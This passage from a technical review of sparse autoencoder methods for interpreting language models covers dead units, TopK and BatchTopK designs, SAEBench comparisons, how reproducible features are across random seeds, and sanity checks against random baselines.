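AuxK is better suited to features of very different frequencies because it doesn't set a target frequency for every unit. Gao and colleagues counted a unit as dead after 10 million tokens without activity. A unit for a feature present on one token in a million would be active about ten times in that span, so AuxK would almost never treat it as dead. The rule would regularly treat a working unit as dead only if its feature were rarer than about one token in 10 million.

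Gradually lowering k has also come back into use. SoftSAE, by Stępień and colleagues, lowers k while making its soft selection steadily sharper. When they removed these schedules, reconstruction became slightly but consistently worse across settings. They attribute this to the schedules making training more like the hard selection the autoencoder uses afterwards. The design that Claude found for Chanin in 2026 also lowers k. Designs that use a sparsity penalty have a similar schedule. Karvonen and colleagues raised the penalty from zero over the first 5,000 steps, so training also started with many active units.

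*Sparse but Wrong* gives a reason for the schedule that Makhzani and Frey did not give. On the artificial data with 11 features active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed L0 gradually over the first 25,000 steps, then kept it at 11 for another 5,000 steps. The autoencoder learned the correct features when L0 started at 20, but many units were still wrong at the end of training when it started at 2, probably because the mixtures that form at a low L0 are hard for gradient descent to undo. Starting with a high k therefore protects against wrong features as well as dead units, but only if the final k is high enough.

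There is no standard remedy for dead units yet. Karvonen and colleagues found transpose initialisation important for avoiding them, which supports one of the two parts of OpenAI's method. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this initialisation with plain squared error and a fixed k of 64. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) instead resamples dead units periodically, an approach that predates AuxK.

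### Reconstruction and feature quality on SAEBench

Makhzani and Frey considered features better if they lowered classification error. Gao and colleagues claimed lower reconstruction error, better detection of known features and simpler explanations. Bussmann and colleagues claimed better reconstruction than TopK.

SAEBench is the broadest comparison of the later designs. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 units and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. All the designs saw the same data in the same order. Four of the eight tests are loss recovered (the effect of reconstructions on the language model's predictions), automated interpretability (the accuracy of written descriptions of units), sparse probing and feature absorption. The other four are:

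- RAVEL: whether changing a few units can alter one fact about something, such as a city's country, without altering others.
- Unlearning: whether suppressing units can remove dangerous knowledge of biology without harming other knowledge.
- Spurious correlation removal: whether removing units can stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender.
- Targeted probe perturbation: whether removing the units for one class affects only the classifier for that class.

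Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK was best at preserving the language model's predictions, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. (P-anneal gradually changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training.) This supports the 2024 claims about TopK and BatchTopK. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most differences were small, although P-anneal and ReLU still did worse.

The order was different on the other tests. Matryoshka autoencoders were best on five of the eight at typical L0 values, despite somewhat worse reconstruction. They use BatchTopK selection but train nested groups of units, so that the smaller groups must reconstruct the input on their own. As the number of units grew, their advantage on tests of separating concepts increased, while most other designs got worse at these tests. Two of the SAEBench researchers, Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda, also helped develop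 Matryoshka autoencoders, and Nanda is a co-author of BatchTopK, so the benchmark is not entirely independent of the designs that score well on it.

ReLU did worse than the other designs on five tests, but the results don't support every criticism of it. The best scores for detecting a concept with a single unit came from ReLU autoencoders with about 65,000 units and an L0 above 200. Gao and colleagues had found TopK generally better than ReLU at much the same task. The scores on this test all fall within a narrow range, so neither result is strong evidence. Automated interpretability scores often don't distinguish the designs, so they neither confirm nor refute OpenAI's claim of simpler explanations.

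*Sparse but Wrong* also shows that when L0 is too low, a correct dictionary reconstructs worse than a wrong one. Bussmann and colleagues compared designs at 16, 32 and 64 active units, well below the 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found best on a different layer of Gemma. The design that reconstructs best at these values may do so partly because it mixes features most effectively.

In 2013, Makhzani and Frey's features reduced a linear classifier's error from 7.20 percent with raw pixels to 1.35 percent on MNIST, and from 23 to 8.6 percent on NORB. But when Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the language model Gemma-2-2B in 2026, classifiers did slightly worse with TopK features than with the model's raw activations. A trained language model has already made many concepts easy for a linear classifier to detect, so an autoencoder can add little accuracy, and its value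 has to come from its individual units.

### Features that depend on the random seed

If an autoencoder finds the features that a language model uses, two autoencoders with different random starting weights should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with pairs of autoencoders trained on the same data in the same order.

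The Hungarian algorithm paired each unit in one autoencoder with a different unit in the other to make the average cosine similarity as high as possible. It was run once on the encoder weights and once on the atoms. A feature counted as shared if both pairings matched it to the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

TopK autoencoders with 32,768 units, trained on Pythia-160M with different random seeds, shared 42 percent of their features. Autoencoders with about 131,000 units, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 percent of the units in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

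On GPT-2, TopK autoencoders reconstructed better than the older ReLU and Gated autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, but they shared fewer features between seeds, even at similar sparsity. Longer training increased the overlap, while more units or a higher k reduced it. Using reproducibility as a guide would therefore favor a lower k, but *Sparse but Wrong* recommends a higher k than most researchers use.

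Paulo and Belrose scored written descriptions of the features. Features that appeared under more seeds scored higher on average, but some that appeared under only one seed also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. A single autoencoder therefore misses features that people can understand. Paulo and Belrose conclude that its features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

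Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear under another seed, across several models, layers, dictionary sizes and designs. Most of the ability to reconstruct activations and preserve predictions came from the stable features. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in text. Their directions changed from seed to seed but stayed within a lower-dimensional subspace that was reproducible.

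Gerasimov and colleagues also combined features from several seeds to build more stable autoencoders that explained as much variance. Their results make the low overlap less of a problem for anyone interested in an autoencoder's main features, but it still matters for anyone who hopes to find every feature, especially rare ones. A low count of dead units can also be misleading, because many live units contribute little.

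### Tests against random baselines

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked how much of an autoencoder's performance depends on what it learns. They first generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random feature directions, with an average of 20 features active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 units and a target L0 of 20, matching the data.

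A feature counted as recovered if some atom had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while BatchTopK recovered three features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, although these two and BatchTopK each explained about two thirds of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all of the recovered features were common ones.

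Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because strictly limiting the number of active features per input leaves less room for alternative solutions. If they are right, the flexibility that improves BatchTopK's reconstruction can also make it harder to find the right features.

However, these artificial data have unusually many active features for their number of dimensions. With 20 random features active in 100 dimensions, the typical interference at an inactive unit is about 0.45 times the strength of a feature. For Gemma-2-2B, with 160 features active in 2,304 dimensions, the same estimate is about 0.26. In the artificial data, even an encoder that used the true feature directions would find only about a third of the active features by ranking all features once. The experiment shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct features, but it may exaggerate how often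 BatchTopK fails on language models.

Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with three restricted versions. One had atoms fixed at random directions, and another had fixed encoder weights. In the third, "soft-frozen" version, atoms could change as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

| Test | Restricted autoencoders | Ordinary autoencoders |
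|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard tests cannot establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. That seems right, and it applies to the tests researchers have used to promote TopK and BatchTopK. But it doesn't show that the ordinary autoencoders learned nothing. The soft-frozen version is much less random than its name suggests, because an atom that starts at right angles to a feature can turn until its cosine similarity with the feature is 0.6 and still satisfy the limit. The other two versions each train one half of the autoencoder, and all three work on activations that a trained language model has already organised.

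The differences are also larger than they look. In sparse probing on the same layer of Gemma, Karvonen and colleagues scored 0.65 using single entries of the residual stream, without any autoencoder. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the restricted autoencoders improved on that score by a little more than half as much as the ordinary ones did.

Karvonen and colleagues used a different baseline, randomising the language model instead of the autoencoder. They trained TopK autoencoders with about 16,000 units on Pythia-1B, once with its trained weights and once with its random starting weights. The autoencoders for the trained model were much better at sparse probing and at removing spurious correlations. They were only slightly better on automated interpretability, so that test barely distinguishes a trained model from a random one. The random model's autoencoders scored higher on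 targeted probe perturbation, though Karvonen and colleagues warn that this score is hard to compare between models.

SAEBench also compared public autoencoders for Gemma with the model's neurons, with principal components and with entries of the residual stream. The autoencoder units were substantially easier to interpret than any of these. This is the paper's best evidence that sparse autoencoders are worth training, but the public autoencoders use JumpReLU, so the result supports sparse autoencoders in general and not TopK in particular.

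### What a named unit responds to

Researchers can also misinterpret a unit that the autoencoder has learned well. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined units that seem to represent reasoning because they are much more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, they took the 100 units with the largest difference in activity. For each unit, they inserted a few of the tokens that activate it most strongly into text without reasoning. Between 45 and 90 percent of the units became active.

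For units that passed this test, they had a language model write more counterexamples. Some were texts without reasoning that activated the unit, and others were paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. None of the units they examined met all their criteria for a reasoning feature.

Their explanation applies to TopK as well as to L1 penalties. Reasoning can take many forms, so its signal in the activations may be spread over many directions, while a word such as "wait" appears in much of it and can have a single direction. Suppose the reasoning signal has a norm of 1 spread over 100 directions, or about 0.1 in each, and the signal for the word has a norm of 0.5 in one direction. TopK with a small k will keep the word's direction and drop most of the others.

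This is stronger evidence against the label than against the autoencoder, since a unit for "wait" may be a good feature. But the label doesn't affect how well the unit reconstructs activations, so a low reconstruction error could not reveal the mistake.
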